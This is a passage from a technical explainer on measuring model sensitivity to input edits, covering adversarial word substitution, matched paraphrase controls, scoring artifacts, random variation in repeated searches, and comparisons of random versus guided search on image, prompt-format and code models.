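They then tightened TextFooler's filters until the average rating was about 4. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means identical word vectors. They also required the whole sentence to stay very similar to the original and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on five datasets, for example from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. On short film reviews, it fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing the grammar checker raised that 10.6% by only one point, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

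Stricter filters also remove fair substitutions, so the second attack searched a smaller S(x). The 71 to 88 points' worth of original flips that it missed were therefore not necessarily all unfair. To count the unfair flips directly, a tester would keep the loose filters, have people judge each flip, and resume the search whenever they rejected one.

It is safer to have people do the model's task on the changed input than to ask them whether the two texts are similar or mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues advise against asking about similarity, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ. Asking about meaning can also fail, because a change can keep the meaning but alter the correct answer. In their example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

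### Side effects and implausible inputs

Comparing the original and changed inputs character by character will catch careless edits, but some side effects are harder to avoid. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester can only change a feature by changing words, and that the model may react to those words for other reasons. For example, swapping a patient's pronouns may have a different effect from changing a line that states the patient's gender. Text edits often violate *treatment variation irrelevance*, the assumption in causal inference that all ways of making a change have the same effect.

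One check is to make the change in several ways and see whether the decision still flips. If one name flips a decision and 20 other names from the same group don't, the cause is probably something about that name, such as its rarity or a famous person who shares it.

An edit can also keep the meaning but make the text unnatural. TextFooler changed the review "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". To measure how noticeable such edits are, Morris and colleagues mixed real and altered film reviews and asked people which ones a computer had changed. People were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's edits and 58.8% of the time with the stricter version's, where guessing would give 50%. When a prediction flips on unnatural text, the odd wording may be the cause rather than the feature, and the flip is weak evidence about how the model will behave on the inputs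 that users will send.

The problem is worse when features are correlated. Suppose a patient's record gives her age as 55 and says that she is past the menopause. Changing only the age to 25 creates a record that almost no real patient would have, and a flip might reflect how the model handles contradictory records. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report that an earlier method of generating changed inputs produced medically inconsistent cases when they applied it to breast-cancer records. They avoided this by pairing real records that differed in at most two features, and built 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets.

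Mayne and colleagues used the pairs to test whether models' explanations of their decisions help to predict other decisions. The pairs suit that purpose well but are less suitable for testing dependence on one feature. When a pair differs in two features, a flip doesn't show which one mattered, and Mayne and colleagues deliberately included pairs with different correct answers. A tester could keep only the pairs that differ in a single feature, but these are scarce when features are strongly correlated.

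The alternative is to edit the records and accept that each edit tests something different. Changing only the age tests whether the model uses age, but it makes the patient implausible. Changing age and menopausal status together keeps the patient plausible, but either feature could have caused a flip. It makes sense to run both edits, and also to add a different kind of contradiction to the original record. If that contradiction flips the prediction as often as the change of age does, there is little reason to attribute the flips to age.

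### When the scorer misreads the answer

A program usually extracts the answer from the model's response, and its mistakes can produce false flips. For example, if the program looks for a letter and a changed prompt leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", the program may record a flip even though the model chose the same answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, examined whether such errors explain earlier reports that language models are very sensitive to prompt wording. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but left the questions unchanged.

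They scored the responses in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, regardless of what the model writes. For open questions, it extracts an answer by fixed rules and compares it with the correct one. In the second method, another language model sees the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the response is right.

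On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of models also became more stable. For the four models that could be scored both ways, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. It rose less on a harder benchmark, GPQA Diamond, from 0.15 to 0.50.

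Conventional scoring can be adequate. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, its rules recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either scoring method.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. Their own human check supports this for average accuracy but not for individual questions. People marked one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the responses were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, some were right and some were wrong, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%. A question counts as mixed even if only one of the 12 templates gave a different result. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average, but the wording can still matter to a user who asks one question.

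A tester can guard against scoring errors by reading the raw responses behind a sample of the flips and rescoring them with a second method. Recording unreadable responses separately also helps, because if the program counts them as "no", a feature that only affects how the model phrases its answer will appear to affect its decisions.

### Models that flip under any edit

Even a fair and natural edit may flip a prediction only because the model is unstable. Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *counterfactual prompting*, which means changing one factor in a prompt and attributing any change in the output to that factor.

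Their first experiment used medical exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis. They removed the questions in which gender was clinically relevant, which left 919. In one version of each question they swapped every word that indicated the patient's gender. For the control, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same share of the text. They ran two models derived from DeepSeek-R1:

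| Model size | Gender swap: flips | Paraphrase: flips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The gender swap had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase on the larger model but not on the smaller one, and even for the larger model the gap was only about 13 of the 919 questions. A tester who measured only the gender swaps would have reported a flip rate of 14.9% for the smaller model and probably attributed it to gender bias.

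Equal rates don't prove that gender is irrelevant to the smaller model. If swapping the gender reliably changes a patient's diagnosis, the model depends on gender in that case, even if a paraphrase might have changed the diagnosis too. The control shows only whether the model is more sensitive to gender than to wording in general. That is usually what people want to know when they ask about bias, and it also affects the remedy, since training a model to ignore gender won't fix a general sensitivity to wording.

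A control edit should change about as much text as the feature edit, because larger edits can flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of text that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A control can therefore hide a real effect if it changes more text than the feature edit, or create a false one if it changes less. For each input, Yang and colleagues made up to 50 attempts to bring the control's share of changed text within half a percentage point of the feature edit's.

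They also tried two simpler baselines. One adds an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." The other reruns the unchanged prompt, which measures random variation but not sensitivity to wording.

**Testing the difference.** Let $s_i$ be input $x_i$ with the feature changed and $c_i$ the same input with the control edit. For flip rates, the quantity to test is

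$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\mathbf{1}[f(s_i)\neq f(x_i)] - \mathbf{1}[f(c_i)\neq f(x_i)]\Big)$$

and a bootstrap over whole inputs gives its uncertainty, as for other scores. If the model exposes its probabilities, the tester can replace the two indicators with a measure of how far the probabilities moved and apply a paired t-test. Yang and colleagues recommend this because a flip rate misses a drop from 95% to 85% confidence. In their simulations, tests on probabilities detected moderate effects that tests on flip rates nearly always missed.

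A reanalysis used this method to repeat part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. It ran 120 tests on 100 case descriptions, one for each combination of three yes/no questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures. After a correction for running so many tests, only five showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrases. All five involved the smaller model and a "colourful" writing style, with exclamations and words like "really". On the question of whether the patient could manage at home, this style flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrases did. The gap may be slightly overstated, because some of the colourful rewrites were too long for any paraphrase to match.

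None of the tests on gender was significant. However, with only 100 cases and flip rates of around 10%, a difference would have to reach about 11 percentage points to pass the corrected threshold, so the flip-rate tests could detect only large effects. Yang and colleagues also note that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which makes the tests stricter than they should be.

The choice of baseline changed the results. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation between identical runs, but 12 of those effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference.

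To check that the method could find an effect, they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The swap flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than the paraphrases did. To check that the method did not find an effect where none was expected, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. For the smaller model, one of the five measures was narrowly significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and the other four were not.

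One gender effect clearly survived in a test where two Qwen3 models had to name the profession of the person in each of 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The models were usually so confident that this rarely changed their answers. For the larger model, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

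**Size and direction.** The biography result came from a regression that estimates the direction of the effect, but most of the other tests compared only how much the answers moved. One of these tests used DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions about people with different demographic profiles. On the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the odds of a "yes" by a factor of 2.7 on average, yet neither this nor any of the other 13 comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline. A paraphrase that raises the odds in half of the scenarios and lowers them in the other half can move the answers just as far without favouring anyone. The negative results are therefore weak evidence against a consistent preference for one group, because these tests could miss it.

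General instability should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. In the hiring experiment of Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's flips divided almost evenly between the two groups of names. This could be instability, but it could also mean that names matter in opposite ways on different CVs. Comparing these flips with those that occur when one name is swapped for another from the same group, or when the same name is run twice, would help distinguish the two explanations.

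### Random variation and repeated tries

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, worked out what this means for someone who can keep trying. If a model answers an input correctly with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it is right on all of N runs is

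$$p^N$$

which shrinks as N grows unless p is 1. They call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. In an experiment on image classifiers that add random noise to each picture, robust accuracy fell steadily as the attacker resubmitted the same image. When they fixed the noise in advance, so that the classifier always gave the same answer, repeated tries had no effect.

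A search for flips makes repeated tries by design. Suppose the name on a CV has no effect on a screener, but each run has a 1% chance of giving a different answer from the recorded one. A fixed set with one changed name per CV will show a flip rate of 1%. A search that tries up to 50 names will flip

$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 39.5\%$$

of the CVs, and a search through 300 names will flip 95%. The tester would have a list of names that apparently change the decision, and none of them would have anything to do with it.

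As with the worst of k, the search will flip fewer CVs if the variation is concentrated in a few of them. The tester can find out how the variation is spread by running the unchanged inputs several times, and can also check whether the recorded answer to the original was a rare one. If it was, nearly every changed version will appear to flip it.

Other faults also grow with the number of tries, because a search keeps whatever flips the prediction. Suppose 2% of the allowed changes alter the correct answer, and the model correctly changes its prediction each time. In a fixed set, these changes add two percentage points to the average flip rate. A random search with 50 tries finds at least one of them on 64% of inputs. Edits that confuse the scorer inflate the flip rate in the same way. An adaptive search may be even quicker to find changes that alter the correct answer, since a substitution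 that partly alters the meaning will often move the model's probabilities and so lead the search to try more changes like it.

### Rerunning flips and searching over controls

The first remedy is to rerun every flip the search finds, using new random samples. The run that produced the flip shouldn't count, because the search selected it for being different. In the example with a 1% chance of a flip per run, a search over 1,000 CVs reports about 395 flips, and only about four would reappear in a single rerun.

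A single rerun can also miss a real flip. If a name changes the decision in 70% of runs, this will happen 30% of the time. It is better to run the original and the changed CV about ten times each and count a flip only if the most common answer differs. For 395 flips this takes 7,900 runs, compared with about 39,500 for the search.

Reruns are useful even without a search. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each input only once, and Mayne and colleagues picked this example from many pairs, so the change could have been partly chance. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely,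 but a few more runs of each version would have been better evidence.

Rerunning the model doesn't rule out general instability, because a deterministic model that reacts to every small edit will reproduce all of its flips exactly. The tester therefore needs a control search that leaves the feature unchanged but uses the same method, query budget and number of candidates, and edits of similar size. For a search through 300 names, the control might try 300 different reference numbers at the top of the CV. If the question is about race, a better control is to search through other names from the applicant's own racial group.

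Feature edits and control edits must get the same number of tries. With the 1% random flips above, a search with 50 tries flips 39.5% of CVs and a single control edit flips 1%, even though neither the name nor the control has any effect. Comparing a search with a single paraphrase would therefore make almost any feature look important.

The comparison should also be paired, since both searches start from the same inputs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 CVs, the name search flips 420 and the control search flips 395. If 270 CVs are flipped by both, the name search alone flips 150 and the control search alone flips 125. Only these 275 CVs distinguish the two searches. If names and controls were equally effective, the number flipped by the name search alone would vary around 137.5 with a standard deviation of about 8.3. The observed 150 is only 1.5 standard deviations above that, so the 420 flips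 would be poor evidence that the name matters more than a reference number.

Sometimes the control search flips nearly every input, so the feature search can't flip many more. The tester can then reduce both search budgets until the control flips fewer inputs, or go back to a fixed set and compare average flip rates, which aren't inflated by repeated tries.

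## Studies that used both methods on the same feature

Researchers can measure how much a search adds only by running it alongside a fixed or random test on the same feature, models and inputs. Several groups have done this for the position of an image, the layout of a prompt and the variable names in a program. Their models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between methods is still useful, especially for seeing whether both rank the models in the same order and lead to the same practical conclusion.

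### Rotated and shifted images

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on pictures that they had turned slightly or moved off-centre. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Three numbers describe any such change: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. They measured accuracy in four ways:

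- with one random change per image;
- with the worst of ten random changes;
- with a gradient-guided search that took 200 steps from a random starting point;
- with a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 combinations per image.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The "augmented" models were trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, and the "pixel-robust" model was trained against small worst-case changes to pixels.

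| Model | Original | One random | Worst of 10 | Gradient | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-robust | 80.2 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
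| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 66.1 | 32.9 |

The augmented CIFAR-10 model did slightly better on randomly moved images than on the originals, but about a third of the images it originally got right have some position on the grid where it fails. A tester who saw only the random result would wrongly conclude that the model ignores position. On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under random changes by five points and accuracy on the grid by only 1.5. This kind of training hardly helped in the worst case, although the random test alone suggests that it solved the problem.

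The order of the models changed much less. The full results cover 19 models, which form 51 pairs that share a dataset. One random change per image ranks only four of these pairs differently from the grid, and in all four the models were within 2.6 points of each other on the random test. The widest of these gaps is between the standard and pixel-robust CIFAR-10 models. That reversal has little practical importance, since both models fail on well over 90% of images at some position.

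Trying ten random changes per image was enough to produce 81% of the grid's drop in accuracy for the standard CIFAR-10 model, 63% for the ImageNet one and 35% for the MNIST one. These changes don't depend on the model's responses, so a fixed set with ten variants per image would work equally well. A tester could also store all 775 grid versions of each image and reuse them for every model. The large gap between the "one random" and "grid" columns therefore comes from trying more variants and keeping the worst result, not from adaptivity.

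The gradient-guided search, the only one of the four that chose changes based on the model's responses, did badly. It reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only to 62.7%, while a single random change reduced it further, so the search's 200 steps gained nothing over a random starting point. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that only climbs gets stuck. On MNIST they found fewer peaks but large flat areas with no slope to follow. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so it may misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it again at a still larger one.

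Testing rotations and shifts separately would have missed many failures. The grid reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 24.7% with rotations alone, 66.2% with shifts alone, and 2.8% with both together. Moving a picture can push part of the object out of the frame. To check whether this caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested models on pictures with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy still fell from 91.8% to under 7%.

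### Why the number of dimensions matters

A grid with m values for each of d numbers has $m^d$ points. A tester can run every point when there are three numbers, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so even two settings for each would give $2^{3072}$ points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts, and likewise explains that it is feasible because there are so few numbers to vary. A model may still fail between grid points, which are 2° apart for angles and 12 pixels apart for ImageNet shifts in the study by Engstrom and colleagues, so accuracy on the grid is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

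The number of dimensions also affects how well random changes work. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared two distances for each input. The first is the length of the smallest change that flips the prediction. The second is the greatest length at which random noise has at most a small chosen probability of flipping it. They proved that for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, the second distance is larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.

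Their running example shows why. Each image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is brighter by a tiny amount a in images with vertical lines and darker by a in images with horizontal lines. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. Changing every pixel by a in the same direction is enough to flip its prediction. For an image with d pixels, this change has length $\sqrt{d}\,a$. Random noise brightens some pixels and darkens others, so most of it cancels in the sum, and it has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long to have the same effect. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that is roughly 10,000a instead of 100a.

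A tester who added random noise to these images could easily miss that the classifier relies on brightness. Changing the brightness of the whole image would reveal this with a fixed test set and no search, but the tester would have to suspect brightness first. Once the tester has chosen a feature, there are only one or a few dimensions to vary instead of thousands.

Random changes become much less likely to flip a linear classifier's prediction as the number of dimensions grows. In three dimensions, a change in a random direction flips the prediction 25% of the time if it is twice as long as the smallest change that can do so, and ten draws find a flip 94% of the time. In 100 dimensions, the chance per draw for a change of the same relative length is about one in 20 million. Real image classifiers aren't linear, but this helps explain why ten random rotations and shifts caused so many errors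 when random pixel noise usually causes few.

### Prompt formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied the layout of prompts that contain a few worked examples. A prompt might put "Passage:" before each text and "Answer:" before each answer, with a line break between them. Their tool, FormatSpread, describes layouts with a small grammar. Each field has a label, a separator such as a colon, and a space for the text. The grammar also covers label capitalisation, the characters between fields, and the numbering of options, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. The user lists the permitted values for each part, and the program combines them. It keeps the words of the labels the same and excludes awkward combinations, such as a line break after each label when the fields share a line.

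The *spread* is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst, with each format applied to the whole dataset. This is a different quantity from the worst-case flip rate, which may use a different format for every question. If c(x, s) is 1 when the model answers question x correctly in format s and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x \min_s c(x,s) \;\le\; \min_s \mathbb{E}_x\, c(x,s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s\, \mathbb{E}_x\, c(x,s)$$

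The left side is robust accuracy over the formats, the middle is accuracy in the worst format, and the right side is average accuracy. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly in one format and only the other half in a second format. It scores 50% in each, so the spread is zero, but it gets no question right in both.

Running 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 runs of the model. FormatSpread saves most of these with *Thompson sampling*, a method for dividing a budget among options of unknown quality:

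1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. After S correct answers in N runs this is a Beta(α + S, β + N − S) distribution, which narrows as N grows. The starting values α and β encode a first guess.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and choose the format with the highest draw.
3. Run the model in that format on a batch of questions that it has not yet answered in that format (20 in the main comparison), and update the distribution.
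4. Repeat until half of the budget is gone. Then use the other half to look for the worst format, choosing the lowest draw each time and starting from the results so far.

The search soon stops testing formats that look mediocre, but it occasionally retests a format with few results because that format's distribution is still wide.

Sclar and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with two other ways of allocating 51,200 runs among 320 formats. "Naive" sampling gives every format the same 160 questions, so it amounts to a fixed set. Upper confidence bound (UCB) sampling is also adaptive, like Thompson sampling, and favours formats that have a high score or few results. They measured the accuracy of the best and worst formats each method picked on all the data, because a format that looks best after a few questions is often partly lucky. Averaged over 31 tasks, Thompson sampling came within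 1 accuracy point of the true spread of the 320 formats, naive sampling within 4, and UCB within 11.

A much smaller test, with ten random formats per task, already showed that format mattered. The median spread was 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models, and it exceeded 70 points on some tasks. Ten formats don't capture the full spread, and testing 20 would increase it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats and 40,000 runs per task, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for Llama 2 70B, though the researchers had to score the two models differently.

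Some spread would appear by chance even if no format were better than another. If 100 of the 1,000 answers were a coin toss in every format and the rest never changed, the best of 320 formats would beat the worst by about 3 points. Medians of 6 or 17 points are larger than that, but a small spread over many formats is weak evidence that any particular format matters.

The choice of format affected the ranking of models too. When one of Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A tester who uses a single fixed format can therefore pick the wrong model, and can discover this by trying a few random formats, without a search.

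Sclar and colleagues also checked whether a search that makes one small change at a time would work. They took sequences of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This happened in 32.4% of sequences on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on other tasks. Three accuracies in random order would do so 33.3% of the time, so a greedy search can't use an improvement after one edit to choose the next. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it treats the formats as separate options and doesn't depend on similar ones performing alike.

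The scoring method may have caused part of the effect. Sclar and colleagues calculated their main spreads by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Hua and colleagues found that this method can exaggerate differences between templates on models from 2024 and early 2025. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much format matters for current models, although individual answers may still depend on format.

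### Variable names and dead code

Variable names and dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) don't change what a program does, so both are natural features for an invariance test. They offer far more options to test than rotation angles do, because a variable can have almost any name.

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked three neural networks. The first, code2vec, predicts a Java function's name from its contents. The other two, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, choose which of a few candidate variables belongs in a blank in a C# program. The search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current variable name, switches to the name that should raise the loss most, checks the prediction and repeats. In one example, code2vec labelled a sorting function "sort" with 98.5% confidence. After the search renamed the variable "array" to "ttypes",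 code2vec labelled the function "contains" with almost complete confidence.

The comparison methods got the same number of tries as the search. On code2vec, one tried random names from the training vocabulary, and another picked names by counting which variable names appeared with which function names in the training data. On the other two networks, the comparison method changed the characters of a name at random. The table gives the percentage of originally correct predictions that each method flipped.

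| Model and change | Random | Training counts | Gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, rename a variable | 65.9 | 46.5 | 94.0 |
| code2vec, add an unused variable | 45.1 | 16.0 | 78.2 |
| GGNN, rename a variable | 3.8 | – | 42.0 |
| GNN-FiLM, rename a variable | 4.4 | – | 16.5 |

Every method leads to the conclusion that code2vec depends heavily on variable names. The names chosen from training counts, which are the closest thing here to a carefully prepared fixed list, flipped fewer predictions than random names did. Choosing variants by a plausible theory of what should confuse a model can evidently make a test weaker.

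The results for GGNN and GNN-FiLM raise more doubts about random testing. Random renaming flipped about 4% of predictions on each, so a tester would conclude that both models depend on names very little and about equally. The guided search flipped 42% on GGNN and 16.5% on GNN-FiLM. It had up to ten steps on GNN-FiLM and only three on GGNN, so the difference would probably have been larger with equal budgets. The random method had the same unequal number of tries, which may be why it flipped slightly more on GNN-FiLM. The search chose some names that no programmer would use, such as "scsqbhj", and a tester who allowed only plausible names might find a smaller difference.

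Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, separated the effect of guidance more cleanly. They applied eight kinds of change that leave a program's behaviour the same. Seven create a gap for a name or a piece of text, such as the name of a new variable. The random and guided conditions differ only in whether they fill this gap at random or by using gradients. The study tested two networks that predict function names, seq2seq and code2seq, and scored them by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct name. The original scores were 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq. The table shows how many points each change removed.

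| Change | seq2seq: random | seq2seq: guided | code2seq: random | code2seq: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace "true" or "false" | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
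| Wrap in an error handler | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Renaming a local variable had no measurable effect on code2seq when the new names were random, but lowered its score by 2.5 points when they were guided. The ranking of features also changed, with renaming a field falling from the second-largest effect under random filling to the sixth-largest under guided filling.

The error handler test shows how a search can change what a test measures. Both conditions add the same structure and differ only in the name of one variable inside it. Random filling lowered seq2seq's score by 2.5 points and guided filling lowered it by 9.4, so most of the larger drop comes from the choice of name. It would therefore be wrong to report the 9.4-point drop as dependence on error handlers.

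Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared four ways of training each network on four datasets, which gives eight rankings. For these tests they applied all eight kinds of change, using either random or guided filling, and kept the most damaging one. The rankings under random and guided filling were identical in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the only difference was the order of ordinary training and simple data augmentation, which scored within half a point of each other. Training against guided changes ranked first every time.

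Guided training beat training against random changes by 0.2 to 1.4 F1 points when the test used random filling, and by 1.3 to 4.5 points when the test used guided filling. Guided training takes a lot of computation, and someone who saw only the random results might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth it.

Guidance also makes testing slower. For code2seq, testing ten altered versions of each of 20,000 programs took 10 minutes to apply the changes, 120 minutes for the gradient step and 60 minutes for scoring. Leaving out the gradient step would have cut the total from 190 minutes to about 70. Using the saved time for more random changes is a reasonable alternative in some cases. For networks with ordinary training, the worst of ten sequences of five randomly filled changes lowered F1 more than a single guided change did in four of the eight cases.

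### Searching around the test inputs

In all of these comparisons, the tester starts from a given set of inputs and varies only the feature. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model that passes such a test would also pass it on slightly different inputs. In their main example, a sentiment model rates "a deep and meaningful film" as 99% positive, and replacing "film" with "movie" makes no difference. For "a short and moving film", the same replacement turns a 73% positive rating into a 70% negative one.

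Their search fixes a pair of synonyms for each test sentence and then changes the other words, using natural replacements proposed by a language model. In each of up to six rounds, it keeps the 20 sentences for which the tested model comes closest to making confident opposite predictions with the two synonyms. The changed sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the original, because the test compares only its two versions, one with each synonym.

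Zhang and colleagues ran their new search on film-review models, including some that earlier researchers had trained to withstand replacements from this list of synonyms. On one of these, a conventional genetic-algorithm search starting from the test sentences succeeded on 23% of them. For 96%, the new search found a nearby sentence where a synonym replacement flipped the model's prediction, after changing an average of 1.3 words. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the two searches have different objectives, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how much better one search is. The results do show that robustness on the test sentences doesn't carry over to sentences very close to them.

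Two things make the 96% less alarming. In a check on 100 successful cases, crowd workers gave the same sentiment to both versions of the new sentence only 71% of the time, so some of the flips may be justified. They did so for 85% of the original sentences, so part of the disagreement is probably noise in the workers' labels. The search also has many sentences to choose from. In another part of the study, changing up to three words in 34 test sentences produced about 2.3 million new ones, or 68,000 per original. Even if only one in 10,000 of these were vulnerable, an ideal search would find one near almost every original.

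Such flips are likely for an even simpler reason. If a model gives "film" and "movie" even slightly different weights, some context will put the two versions on opposite sides of its decision boundary, and a search that can edit the context will tend to find it. The size of the change in probability is therefore more informative than the flip. In the example above, the probability of "positive" fell by a large amount, from 73% to 30%.

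For gender bias, Zhang and colleagues instead measured how much a swap such as "actor" for "actress" changes the predicted sentiment, averaged over all the sentences near the original test sentences. They chose as starting points 34 test sentences on which the swaps had almost no effect. When they changed up to three other words, a clear bias appeared for most word pairs, in the same direction as on the full test set. The bias was smaller in a model trained on gender-swapped data.

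This second experiment needed no search on the tested model, because a separate language model wrote the new sentences. The result is a larger fixed set, built to make up for a lack of suitable test inputs. For example, only two of the original sentences contained "actor" or "actress", and the measured bias for that pair changed sign after the expansion to 141,780 sentences. Those sentences all derive from the same two originals, so they provide much less information than their number suggests, and a few dozen independent sentences would be better evidence.

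### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

Clear differences between models mostly held when the method changed. The two tests of image position agreed on 47 of 51 pairs, and the same training method did best in both tests of code models in every case. Near-ties in random tests were much less reliable. GGNN and GNN-FiLM looked alike under random renaming but very different under search, and guided training's lead was several times larger in most of the guided tests than in the random ones. Random results close to zero were the most misleading, as with the augmented CIFAR-10 model and local variable names in code2seq. Prompt format is different because the ranking could change from one random format to another, so the mistake there was using only one format.

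The studies conflict on whether using the model's responses to choose changes helps. Gradients were very effective for variable names and useless for rotations of ordinary photographs. Of the adaptive methods for prompt formats, one beat equal sampling and the other did much worse. The number of dimensions explains part of this, since random draws cover three dimensions far better than they cover a vocabulary of thousands of names. The other part is whether a partly successful change helps the search find a fully successful one. A name that raises a code model's loss often leads to one that raises it further, but finding a better angle or separator gives little indication of how well nearby ones will work. Testers can't always tell in advance whether guidance will help, but they can check by giving random changes the same number of runs as the search, as Yefet and colleagues did.

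## Reusing flips found on one model, and how fixed sets lose their value

Running a new search on every model is slow, and it gives each model a different set of changed inputs, which makes the scores hard to compare. A tester can instead search on one or more *source models*, save the changed inputs that flipped their predictions, and test other models on those inputs. The saved inputs form a fixed set, but the search selected them for their effect on the source models.

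### The transfer rate

Let D be the saved pairs of an original x and a changed version s, all of which flip the source model f. The *transfer rate* to another model g, the target, is the share of these pairs that also flip g:

$$T_{f \to g} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}[g(s)\neq g(x)]$$

Suppose the search flipped 60% of inputs on the source model, with one change saved for each, and half of these changes also flip the target model. The target's worst-case flip rate on the same inputs is then at least 30%, a bound found without any search on the target. As with any search, the result is weak evidence about the target's average flip rate.

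A transfer rate also needs a baseline. If 40% of the saved changes flip the target's prediction but random changes from S(x) flip it 35% of the time, the search on the source model added very little. Many studies count how often the target gets the changed input wrong, which includes inputs it already got wrong before the change.

### Why some flips transfer and others don't

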